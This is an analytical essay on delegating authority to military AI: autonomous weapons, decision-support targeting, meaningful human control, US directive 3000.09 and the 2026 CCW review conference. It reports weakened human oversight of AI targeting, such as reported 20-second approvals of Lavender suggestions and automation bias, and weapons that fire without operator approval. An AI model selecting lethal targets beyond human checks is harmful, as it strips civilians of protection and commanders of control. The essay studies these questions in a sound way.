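# How much authority commanders should delegate to military AI systems, and how much they should keep

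## What it means to delegate authority to a military AI system

Military AI is software that does work soldiers and staff officers used to do by looking, comparing and judging. It picks vehicles out of drone video, ranks possible targets, drafts plans and, in some weapons, fires. In *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (2025), Trabucco and Larsen describe how Ukrainian forces use it to watch Russian troop movements and find targets, and how the Israeli military has used it to nominate targets in Gaza. They also observe that AI has moved beyond individual weapons into the planning and command of whole operations. The spread is uneven. In December 2025, Heininger wrote in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* that the US Army did not yet have algorithms in its foxholes.

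Once software does this sort of work, a commander has to decide how much authority to delegate to it. That depends first on what a commander can delegate.

### Command, control and delegation

NATO defines "command and control" as a single term covering the authority, responsibilities and activities of commanders in directing forces. For machines, it helps to define the two separately. Command is the legal authority to decide and give orders, with responsibility for the outcome. Control is the means by which a commander directs, monitors and corrects what subordinates and systems do. The Australian Defence Force's basic doctrine on the subject, *Command* (2024), treats command as mainly an art and control as mainly a science, concerned with movement rates, supply consumption and reports to compare with the plan.

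*Understanding Command and Control* (Alberts and Hayes, 2006), a study published by a Pentagon research programme, uses a heated room to distinguish command from control. Command is choosing the temperature, and control is mostly the thermostat switching the heater on when the room cools to one preset reading and off when it warms to another. More generally, command sets the goal, assigns roles and fixes the constraints. Control makes adjustments within those constraints and refers the matter back to command when the situation calls for a change beyond them. This rarely causes problems with a thermostat, which only compares one number with another. But software that decides whether a shape on a screen is an enemy vehicle is making what people used to call a judgment, and it may be unable to recognise when it should refer the matter back.

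The two works disagree about who commands. Alberts and Hayes focus on the functions of command, and allow that several people, or nobody in particular, might perform them. The Australian Defence Force gives command authority to an individual, never to a group. A machine could in principle take over part of command on the functional view, but under doctrine, which serving officers have to follow, it can only act under somebody's authority.

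Delegation means letting a person or system make a class of decisions within stated limits, while the commander stays responsible. Small Wars Journal's *Commandership* states that a commander can delegate authority but not accountability. The Australian doctrine illustrates this with a 2017 American raid in Yemen in which a US serviceman died, an aircraft was lost and there were between four and twelve civilian casualties. General Joseph Votel, who headed US Central Command, told a Senate committee, "I am responsible for this mission." Others had carried out the raid, but the Australian Defence Force holds commanders accountable for what happens under their command, regardless of personal knowledge, contribution or fault.

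The rule prevents commanders from escaping blame by delegating. A human subordinate can also answer for what went wrong, but a machine cannot. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* points out, in defending human authority over machine-generated options, that a court can punish a commander but not a robot. Responsibility for whatever a commander delegates to software therefore stays entirely with the people around it.

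Most Western forces profess to delegate through mission command, in which the commander states the purpose and limits of a task and leaves subordinates to choose how to do it. It goes back to the Prussian reforms of the nineteenth century, when armies began to fight over distances and at speeds too great for one headquarters to direct. The Australian Defence Force places it at one end of a spectrum, with detailed and prescriptive orders at the other, and expects commanders to move between them. Its model is John Monash, who in 1918 let his subordinates reshape the plan for the attack on Hamel and then held them strictly to it once the fighting began. Commanders stay involved after delegating a task, and the doctrine's formula is "set, follow, check, support and adapt". Subordinates need competence, the commander's trust and a firm enough grasp of the purpose to depart from the plan when it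 no longer fits. Much of the argument about military AI is over whether a machine can meet any of these requirements.

### Three kinds of system

"Military AI" is a loose label for machines that work, and go wrong, in quite different ways.

The oldest military AI systems are rule-based defensive weapons. The Phalanx gun on American warships uses radar to measure an incoming object's speed and course, and can fire by itself if they meet criteria that people set beforehand. Alberts and Hayes would call this a simple decision, in which a template connects the values of a few variables to a specific action. Such decisions are easy to automate. An engineer can read the rule, but it can fail in cases its writers did not foresee.

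In learned target recognition, engineers train a model on many labelled examples, such as images or radar returns, until it can sort new ones. The model follows no written rule, and nobody can fully explain why it sorts them as it does. Ukraine's Saker Scout drone uses such a model to identify targets, and it navigates by sight when the enemy jams satellite navigation. Trabucco and Larsen, relying on a 2023 press report, say Ukrainian forces have used it in a fully autonomous mode.

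The newest systems are language models, which generate text, and agents, which also act on their own, for example by querying a database or giving work to other software. Headquarters can use them to summarise reports, draft orders and compare courses of action. *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) describes a hypothetical infantry company in 2028 whose captain issues orders while algorithms assess the terrain, the readiness of the troops and the relevant doctrine. Plans written by these systems are harder to test than the output of a target classifier, which chooses from a short list of labels, so that testers can count its mistakes. Plans are open-ended, and a bad one may read as smoothly as a good one.

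### In, on and out of the loop

A system's authority is usually described by the role a person plays in its decisions. A person *in the loop* approves each action. A person *on the loop* watches the system act and can stop it. When the person is *out of the loop*, nobody can approve or stop the system's actions once it is active. Annett and Giordano (2025) point out in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* that autonomy belongs to particular functions, and that having some autonomous functions does not make a whole system autonomous. For example, a machine may sort sensor data on its own but still need a person's approval to shoot.

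An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A decision-support system proposes targets, plans or assessments for a person to act on. In principle, the distinction is clear and depends on whether a person gives the final approval. Software that searches the data, flags people as suspicious and ranks them is still decision support if a person then approves the strike.

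Israel's Gospel system combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors to help commanders choose targets quickly. Its Lavender system looks for patterns of behaviour that suggest someone is a combatant. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, an article from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, cites reporting from Gaza that some targeting decisions took as little as 20 seconds, and that the human check in practice amounted to confirming that the person was male. These press reports cover only some decisions, and a 20-second check does not by itself prove that an officer failed to think. But confirming someone's sex cannot reveal that the software has picked out the wrong man. If the press reports are right, the software had in effect chosen the targets of those strikes, even though a person was in the loop.

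The influence can also be subtler. Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark, quoted by Project Ploughshares, point out that people who see only one or a few options find it hard to choose anything else. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* expects junior leaders to follow recommendations with less scrutiny as they grow more confident in the software, especially when time is short, so that decision support gradually becomes decision automation without anyone ordering the change.

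### Timeliness, relevance and robustness

Arguments for and against delegation often appeal to the timeliness, relevance and robustness of command and control. A decision is timely if it arrives while it can still affect the outcome, and relevant if it rests on current information that matters to the commander's purpose. Command and control is robust if its performance holds when conditions change, equipment fails or an enemy interferes.

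Timeliness, relevance and robustness all appear in the command-and-control research of the early 2000s, where Alberts and Hayes defined them as things one might measure. They judge timeliness by comparing when information or a decision arrives with when someone needs it, and relevance by the proportion of the information that bears on the task. They define robustness as effectiveness across a range of tasks, situations and conditions. They use "resilience" for recovery from damage, but in discussions of AI it is simpler to let robustness cover both. They list these terms alongside accuracy, completeness and many others. They also warn that relevance is easy to understand but very hard to apply, because outside familiar and predictable settings nobody can list in advance everything that will matter. Anyone trying to specify a machine's inputs before a battle faces the same problem.

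They use a meat thermometer to show that such qualities compete. One design tells the cook instantly and correctly whether the roast is rare, medium or well done. Another gives the temperature to within a degree, but as it was 30 seconds ago. Which is more useful depends partly on how fast the meat is heating. A commander targeting a mobile missile launcher faces a similar choice. Firing at once on a satellite picture 20 minutes old is timely but may hit an empty field. Sending a drone for a second look makes the information relevant but may give the launcher time to shoot first. Live video would provide timely and relevant information until the enemy jammed the link, and then a crew with only standing orders would be better placed. More generally, Lyle notes in *Fundamental C2 functions, tensions and tradeoffs* that close control lets a commander adjust to changing circumstances but needs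 communication and coordination to work.

The Australian Defence Force ranks relevance first among the qualities of information and accuracy second, both ahead of timeliness. Its rule of thumb is that late information is as good as none, while irrelevant or inaccurate information is worse than none. By that standard, a fast system that misinterprets a situation does more harm than a slow one that reports too late. The ranking does not justify needless delay, however. Under the same doctrine, commanders should act on imperfect information when waiting would do too much harm.

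### Limited understanding

Alberts and Hayes distinguish agile decisions, which still work when circumstances change, from brittle ones, which work well only if the situation is as expected. They argue that a commander in a familiar setting can optimise and accept some brittleness. A learned system is optimised on familiar cases, so it matters a great deal whether the system or the person using it can tell when a case is no longer familiar.

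Limited understanding is a system's inability to grasp purpose and context well enough to notice when its learned patterns no longer apply. Using the term doesn't require taking a position on whether machines understand anything. A commander needs to know how the system behaves when it encounters something unusual. For example, a basic image classifier will assign one of its trained labels to whatever the camera shows, however strange, unless its designers have given it a way to decline.

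Human experts also rely on patterns. Alberts and Hayes describe experiments in which strong chess players could usually rebuild a board from a real game after seeing it, but not when the pieces were placed at random. Still, an experienced player would presumably see that the random board did not come from a real game. Alberts and Hayes also observe that experienced people pay attention to what is missing from a picture, since a gap may point to faulty information or deception. A commander relying on a machine would miss this habit of suspicion most. Annett and Giordano go further and claim that present systems cannot accurately interpret intent or weigh the moral consequences of an action. They did not test this claim, and models have advanced a good deal since they wrote in September 2025, so it is better to measure the limit for each system and task.

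### An air-defence commander

For example, a commander's battery might protect a power station from drones. Radar and cameras feed a learned classifier, which labels each approaching object as an enemy attack drone, a friendly drone, a civilian aircraft or a bird, and attaches a confidence score. The classifier is currently used for decision support. An operator reads the label on a screen, and the commander or a delegated officer approves each shot. The software also has a firing mode, in which the label "enemy attack drone" is enough to fire the gun, whether or not an operator is watching and able to stop it.

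The commander wants to keep the power station running without shooting down a medical helicopter or the army's own returning drones. The enemy can send many drones at once, jam the battery's communications, or build something the classifier has never seen. Annett and Giordano would allow more latitude to functions that classify sensor data and require immediate human evaluation and approval for engaging a target, which here means leaving the firing mode off. The classifier still strongly influences the decision, because the officer who approves the shot may see little beyond what it displays. Switching the mode on would require further decisions about which objects it may fire at, over what area, during which hours, and who can shut it down.

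Views on what this commander should do fall into four groups. Advocates of meaningful human control hold that people must understand, direct and be able to answer for each use of force. Read strictly, this requires keeping the firing mode off. Defenders of appropriate human judgment, the standard in the US directive on autonomy in weapons, would base the battery's level of human involvement on policy and the commander's judgment. Others would command the machine much as they would a subordinate under mission command. They would give it orders and let it fire within an operating envelope, the tested and authorised limits of place, time, target type and conditions. A fourth group would first sort the battery's tasks, perhaps with one of the scales engineers use to grade automation, and delegate only those that need little judgment.

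## The case for human control over every use of force

The main advocates of meaningful human control are the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation behind the Geneva Conventions; Human Rights Watch; Stop Killer Robots, a campaign that Human Rights Watch helped found and that includes more than 300 groups; and the many governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons. The British group Article 36 introduced the phrase to the debate in 2013. Meaningful human control can allow a weapon to fire without a person approving each shot. The ICRC would let a warship's gun shoot down an incoming missile on its own, but would ban a drone that hunts infantry on its own.

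### The argument from dignity

A soldier who shoots someone has usually seen a human being and could have decided not to fire, while a sensor only matches a warm, upright, moving shape to a stored profile. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) objected that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that machines have neither morality nor mortality, and so should not hold the power of life and death over people. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC jointly appealed for a treaty and called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross" (*Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*).

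The obvious difficulty is that people killed in war have never been treated with much dignity. Nobody looks at the person killed by an artillery shell fired from 20 kilometres away. Advocates of human control can reply that the gunner at least chose that place at that moment, while the user of an autonomous weapon leaves that choice open. But this reply depends mostly on whether somebody decided on the particular attack, and rather little on the victim's dignity.

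The argument also doesn't depend on how accurate the machine is, so it would apply equally to one that killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Its supporters consider this a strength, but anyone who cares mainly about the number of civilians killed will give the argument less weight because of it. Since the argument concerns people as targets, it doesn't apply to machines that shoot down missiles.

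### Judging a particular attack

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) does not cover ethics, and its legal argument would hold even if nobody accepted the argument from dignity. Under the law of war, anyone planning an attack must aim only at combatants and military objectives (distinction). They must not attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive relative to the military advantage (proportionality). They must also take every feasible precaution, which includes checking the target and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

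A commander ordering an ordinary air strike can make these judgments about a known building at a known hour. An autonomous weapon strikes whatever its sensors match to a target profile, such as the shape, heat and speed of one type of tank, so the commander does not know in advance what it will strike, or exactly where and when. The ICRC treats each engagement as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, because a person may be unable to make the judgments after that. Before activating it, the commander must therefore be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. The commander can do this only if tight limits keep the number of possible strikes small.

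The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about what counts as one attack, and it accepts that several strikes can sometimes share a justification. For example, if a force sends loitering weapons against radars as part of an assault on an air-defence system, the commander may weigh each strike's advantage in light of the whole assault. Strikes without such a connection each need their own justification.

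Human targets are the hardest case, because their legal status can change within seconds. To a sensor, a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look much like one who is about to aim it. States differ on whether a white flag means surrender or an offer to talk. A civilian stealing weapons from a base is a lawful target during the theft if the purpose is to help the enemy, but remains protected if it is to sell them. The ICRC adds that a swarm unable to recognise the wounded or the surrendering could leave no survivors and so might violate the ban on denying quarter.

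A tank, a warship or a military radar is easier to judge in advance because it is a military objective by nature and will usually still be one when the weapon strikes. A utility truck carrying soldiers is a military objective only while the soldiers are using it, and similar trucks may be carrying fleeing families.

The ICRC argues that a generalised profile cannot reliably recognise surrender or injury. It supports this with examples, not trials, and a profile built on heat and shape is crude compared with current models that can interpret video, so better technology may weaken the claim. The ICRC also argues that legal duties fall on people. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions addresses some of its precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and better software would not change that.

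The legal claim alone doesn't justify a ban, however. If the law requires a person to judge all the possible strikes before activation, a commander with good test data might be able to do so even for a weapon aimed at people, provided civilians and surrendering soldiers were very unlikely to appear in the area. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage" a realistic case like this but doesn't rule one out, so its proposed ban also rests on ethics and on the history of landmines.

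### What the advocates would forbid and allow

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and weapons whose effects the user cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. In a paper for diplomats, the ICRC (2026) says it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons, and the others would remain lawful under restrictions. They could attack only military objectives by nature, and only where no civilians or civilian objects were present. The treaty would limit how long they operate, the area they cover and how many times they strike. As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and shut it down in time. A weapon that did not allow this would need a way to destroy or disable itself.

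Much of this matches what armed forces already do. The ICRC says that most autonomous weapons in use today defend against missiles and other projectiles, or attack objects such as radars and warships, usually away from civilians. An operator supervises almost all of them and can intervene. The main exception is landmines, which are crude autonomous weapons because the victim sets them off. States restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996. In 1997, a large majority decided to ban anti-personnel mines rather than keep restricting them.

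The ICRC concludes that bans work best before anyone fields the weapon, as with the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. But it concedes that anti-personnel mines survive because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their potential adversaries do. Autonomous weapons look more useful than blinding lasers did, and many armed forces already own the components, so I expect landmines to be the better precedent.

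Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots go further and also want limits on software that only advises. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, until rules exist to prevent the de facto automation of life-and-death decisions. For control to be meaningful, the speed and scale of the work must also stay within the user's mental capacity. An armed force that speeds up its own targeting could not then use lack of time as an excuse for skipping checks. The ICRC's legal paper does not cover decision-support systems. If press reports about Israel's Lavender system are right, the moratorium would cover an officer's 20-second approval of its suggestion, but the ICRC's proposed rules would not.

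The air-defence battery is a borderline case under the ICRC's rules. An attack drone is a military objective by nature, so the firing mode meets the rule limiting targets to such objectives. The classifier is more doubtful, because the ICRC lists weapons that use machine learning among those likely to be unpredictable, especially if they keep learning after activation. The battery's location is a bigger problem, because the power station is a civilian object with civilians inside and medical helicopters fly past it. A rule against autonomous fire near civilians suits a warship on the open sea, but a strict reading would keep the firing mode off in places where civilians most need the protection.

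### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out to say what control consists of. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action when the process that produces it is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this idea to processes that involve both people and machines, and proposed two conditions for control.

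The first requirement, tracking, is that the whole system, including its human members, must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts of the situation. One way to check is to ask whether the system would still have fired if there had been a good reason not to.

The second is tracing, which requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

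Suppose the battery's firing mode is on and a medical helicopter approaches. If the classifier labels it correctly, the gun holds fire, and to that extent the battery tracks the commander's reasons. If an attack drone is passing over a school, the commander would want to wait, because the wreckage could land on the children, but none of the classifier's four labels describes what is below the target. The commander can fix this in advance by forbidding fire over the school. A weather balloon, which fits none of the four labels, is harder to plan for.

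Turning the automatic firing mode off does not guarantee tracking either. An officer who knows about the school can hold fire. But if the officer sees only the "enemy attack drone" label and approves it within two seconds every time, the battery still responds only to the label.

Tracing can fail when different people hold different parts of the relevant knowledge. The manufacturer's engineers might know that the classifier often confuses drones with large birds, but not that this battery stands beside a wetland. The commander might know about the wetland but never have seen the test results, and the operator might have been taught only how to work the controls. Nobody is then well placed to foresee the gun firing at a flock of geese. Responsibility would be much easier to trace if the commander had studied tests in similar conditions and then personally authorised the firing mode, knowing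 who would have to answer for a bad shot. Whether a court could convict that commander is a separate question.

So a battery that fires by itself could pass both tests, while one whose officer approves every shot could fail both. This challenges the view that meaningful control is the same as a person's approval, and it gives some support to commanding machines through limits set in advance. But the account doesn't settle whose reasons count when the commander, the government and the people living under the flight path disagree, or how reliably a system must respond to those reasons.

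### Whether "meaningful" is too vague

The United States objects to the term "meaningful human control", and so do some people who want humans firmly in charge. *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (Holland Michel, 2026) argues that "meaningful" covers nearly anything. Supporters of a total ban take it to mean a hand on the trigger. Others would count an engineer who writes part of the targeting code as exercising some control, even if the weapon then chooses its targets alone. A designer told to provide meaningful control could build either system. Holland Michel also finds the standard too passive, since an armed force can have a kill-switch and a clear chain of command while nobody is paying attention.

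Holland Michel proposes "mindful human control" instead. The user would have to be present, conscious and undistracted, and aware of their own tiredness, biases and gaps in information. An interface could help by making the user check other sources for signs of civilians near the target before it accepts an approval. After an accident, investigators could ask whether the user was attentive, and whether the user had trusted the machine uncritically or dismissed it blindly. Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute has made a similar proposal, "meaningful human deliberation".

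I'm not convinced that "mindful" is more precise than "meaningful". Holland Michel calls mindfulness measurable but gives no measure, and "undistracted" may be just as hard to test as "meaningful". The compulsory cross-check is more useful, because an engineer can build it and an inspector can check that it is there. Mindfulness is also hard to apply to missile defence. If nobody can rush a mindful act, as Holland Michel maintains, there is no time for one when a gun must fire within a few seconds. The mindful decision would have to be the earlier one to switch the gun on.

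Another reply is to rely less on the word "meaningful". The ICRC lists what a designer should limit (targets, area, duration and number of strikes) but gives no figures. States have agreed on figures before. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a weapon only if it meets several conditions, including that it holds fewer than ten submunitions and that each can engage a single target and destroy itself. The law of war also depends on words like "excessive" and "feasible", which commanders learn to apply through training and argument over cases. "Meaningful" can fairly be defended as a legal standard on the same grounds, but an engineer writing a specification would still need figures.

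### The November 2026 review conference

Governments have mostly argued about such rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023 the parties asked a group of experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group's *Rolling text* (2025) uses a definition of an autonomous weapon close to the usual one. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reports that by August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, were ready to negotiate based on the group's draft.

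The draft included much of what the ICRC wanted: it required human judgement and control, with specific measures for putting them into practice, and prohibited using weapons whose effects the user could not anticipate and limit. But in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC objected that the draft did not ban targeting people and had dropped an earlier rule limiting such weapons to military objectives by nature. The ICRC still thought the draft was good enough to start negotiations. According to a UN transcript, the experts' chair told a preparatory meeting that they had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September.

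The review conference met in Geneva in November. JURIST names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leaders of the push for a binding protocol. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate one by 2028, and that about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Stop Killer Robots published its count under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST describes the 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

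The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and its procedural objections blocked the agenda on the first day. The ICRC partly agrees with Russia, in that it believes existing rules impose strict limits. But it wants a treaty because states disagree about what those limits are, and because it thinks some of the dangers call for new rules.

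Løvold, who plainly favours a treaty, describes how the text was weakened during the final night. The proposed "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 they were gone. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and only afterwards will the parties decide whether it is to be binding.

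Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. I find the ICRC's view more persuasive because the pro-treaty states got two more years of drafting, and under the consensus rule any party can still block a binding text at the end.

They could negotiate elsewhere, as states did over anti-personnel mines in 1997, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States and Russia never joined the mine treaty. For now, a commander deciding whether to switch on a battery's firing mode has to work from the existing law of war and their government's policy.

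## The case for leaving the level of human judgment to policy and commanders

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. Officials and commanders decide what is appropriate for each weapon and mission. Defenders of this approach argue that a ship's anti-missile gun and a drone circling over a city differ too much for one rule to suit both.

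### Why the United States rejects "human control"

American diplomats have argued this in Geneva for years. A US government paper of August 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a commentary from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the West Point military academy, gives an example close to the air-defence battery, in which a counter-drone system under serious threat may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition over a city.

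In March 2025 the US delegation told the UN expert group that existing law does not require a fixed standard of human control, and that such a standard could needlessly restrict legitimate weapons. According to the Lieber Institute, the delegation repeated this in March 2026 and explicitly rejected the term "human control". It proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

Requiring human control is different from requiring human judgment and care. An inspector can look for control in the weapon itself, by checking its stop button, its data link and what its screen shows the operator. Judgment and care are qualities of a person's decision, and a commander may exercise them hours before the weapon fires, when choosing where and when to switch it on. A "good faith" standard is also easy to meet. A commander who honestly but wrongly believed that a weapon would spare civilians would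 seem to meet it, whereas the ICRC would ask whether that commander could adequately predict what the weapon would do.

The Lieber Institute finds the same three arguments in every American statement to the group. The first is that the law of war already requires human judgment where it matters, in distinguishing targets, weighing civilian harm and taking precautions. The second is that fixed standards would handicap forces whose enemies ignore them. The third is that people remain accountable throughout, because commanders set the limits of the mission and lawyers review the weapon before anyone fields it.

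The legal argument is the strongest, but it can't settle the question while states disagree about what the law requires. The argument that an enemy might ignore a restraint would also count against some restraints the United States already accepts, including the ban on blinding lasers. The accountability argument overlooks that a commander can be fully accountable for a weapon and still have had very little influence over what it hit.

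The Pentagon has taken much the same position with its suppliers. In its dispute with the AI company Anthropic, it resisted contract terms restricting fully autonomous weapons and insisted on access for "any lawful use". In its view, law and government policy should set the limits, and vendors should not add their own.

### The standard and the senior review

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. When it was first issued, the Federation of American Scientists reported that its aim was to reduce the chance and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". Most of the directive's detailed requirements still deal with accidents.

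The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, like a homing missile that locks on after launch. An autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, though some are operator-supervised, meaning a person can override them (DefenseScoop, 2023). The judgment standard applies to all of these weapons. Judgment means deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than controlling it manually, so a commander can exercise it before activation and let the weapon pick its own targets afterwards.

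Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Instead, it requires two approvals for any weapon that falls under the senior review, in addition to the usual legal review and realistic testing. Before formal development starts, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must agree again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI officials advises them, but Breaking Defense reported that the senior officials still make the decision. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent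 military need".

Many weapons never reach these officials. The directive exempts most semi-autonomous weapons, and also some operator-supervised ones that defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle against incoming objects. The air-defence battery might well qualify for the second exemption when its firing mode is on and an operator is watching. A weapon's category can also depend on a setting. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons the military fields as semi-autonomous are capable of acting autonomously, and only policy prevents them from being used that way. The battery is one of these weapons while its firing mode is off.

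A larger gap is that the directive covers only weapons. It excludes mines, cyber tools, unarmed platforms and anything else that isn't a weapon system, so it doesn't cover software that only proposes targets. Yet proposing targets may now be American forces' heaviest use of AI. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* quotes a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief AI officer that AI helped the military hit 2,000 separate targets in Iran within 96 hours. The directive would have applied to some of the munitions used, but not to the software that helped choose the targets.

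### Ronald Arkin and the ethical case

The ethical case for this flexibility starts from the fact that soldiers who are frightened, exhausted or grieving sometimes kill people they had no right to kill. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A soldier at a checkpoint may have seconds to decide whether an approaching car carries a bomb, and may die by wrongly guessing that it doesn't. A robot could wait, because it has no need to protect itself. It also would not act out of revenge, and it need not cling to a first impression under stress, as people often do.

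Arkin also designed an "ethical governor", software that would check each proposed attack against constraints based on the law of war and the rules of engagement, and block any attack that violated them. He wanted machines to do better than human soldiers, but did not require them to be perfect. He did not think existing robots met that standard, and he later supported a moratorium until they could.

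If a machine protected civilians better than a person at some task, requiring a person to approve every shot would lead to more civilian deaths. Nobody can say in advance which machines will do better, or at which tasks, so it seems better to set the level of human involvement according to the evidence than to fix it in a treaty. Discretion also lets a commander use the same weapon differently as conditions change. The battery's commander might switch on the autonomous firing mode during a large raid, when the airspace is closed and every friendly aircraft is on the ground, and switch it off when a medical helicopter needs to land. The ICRC's proposed rule against autonomous fire near civilians would forbid using that mode in either situation, even if waiting for approval meant that more drones reached the people in the power station.

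This is a serious argument, but it proves less than it first appears to. Much of the benefit comes from taking the soldier out of danger, and a remotely operated gun does that while keeping a person in the loop. Its operator, who is not in danger, can also wait before firing. Arkin's argument for removing the operator too is strongest when a person could not take part anyway, because the enemy has jammed the link or an incoming missile is seconds away.

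The governor also depends on its inputs. A constraint against attacking civilians works only if the classifier has recognised the civilian, and a written rule can't catch a learned classifier's mistakes. A machine that feels no fear will still fire at a farmer if it mistakes his shovel for a rifle. Arkin's argument doesn't settle whether machines make fewer such mistakes than frightened soldiers, which has to be measured for each task.

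Several American officers make a more modest ethical argument. Retired general Joseph Votel favours using AI to help select targets because, he told Task & Purpose, the military collected far more information in campaigns against terrorist groups than its analysts could process. David Deptula, who planned much of the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, calls appropriate human judgment "the standard that matters". He accepts AI that supports targeting but objects to AI that controls it.

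### The order to revise the directive

The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a memorandum on AI in national security that President Trump signed on 5 June, gives the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. The update is meant to ensure that the Pentagon adopts AI deliberately and keeps the systems it adopts within the chain of command. Elsewhere the memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. It also directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It does not address whether to keep the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard.

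The 90 days ran out in early September. As of early December, the 2023 directive still seems to be the latest public version, which could mean that the Pentagon missed the deadline or that it updated the directive without publishing the change. Even if the change was unpublished, US law would require the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to warn against a rushed update. Gallego discusses friendly fire and civilian deaths, but he also raises a less familiar danger, that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied troops or local civilians so that the host country restricts American bases or flights. If that is right, a commander deciding what is "appropriate" has to consider the alliance as well as the mission.

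NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes Senator Mike Rounds predicting that any AI policy will be out of date within six months, which is an argument for rules the Pentagon can revise. Horowitz told NOTUS that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, though he would like Congress to put the human role into law. Several bills before Congress would partly do that.

The Pentagon's own reassurance is harder to accept. An official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", but the 2023 text doesn't require one. It allows for autonomous weapons and sets out how to approve them. The official may have been describing what American forces do now, but those forces could stop without breaching the directive.

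### The targeting doctrine and the new command

The other changes of 2026 are known mainly from press reports. On 25 June Bloomberg reported that in April the Pentagon had approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the guidance on how American forces find, choose and strike targets. The Pentagon has not released the new edition, and the latest public one dates from 2018.

*USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report that a human operator initiates each action under the existing procedures, while under the new text AI systems would start some steps of the process under a person's supervision. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) gives what appear to be the doctrine's words, "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also quotes a warning in the doctrine against relying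 too heavily on AI output. Without the doctrine's text, outsiders can't check either quotation or its context.

Wondrasek reads a great deal into the word "actions" in concluding that the sentence "ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger". American forces divide the targeting of a moving or fleeting target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The reported wording fits software that turns a drone's camera towards a suspicious truck as well as software that fires a missile at it, because both have initiated an action.

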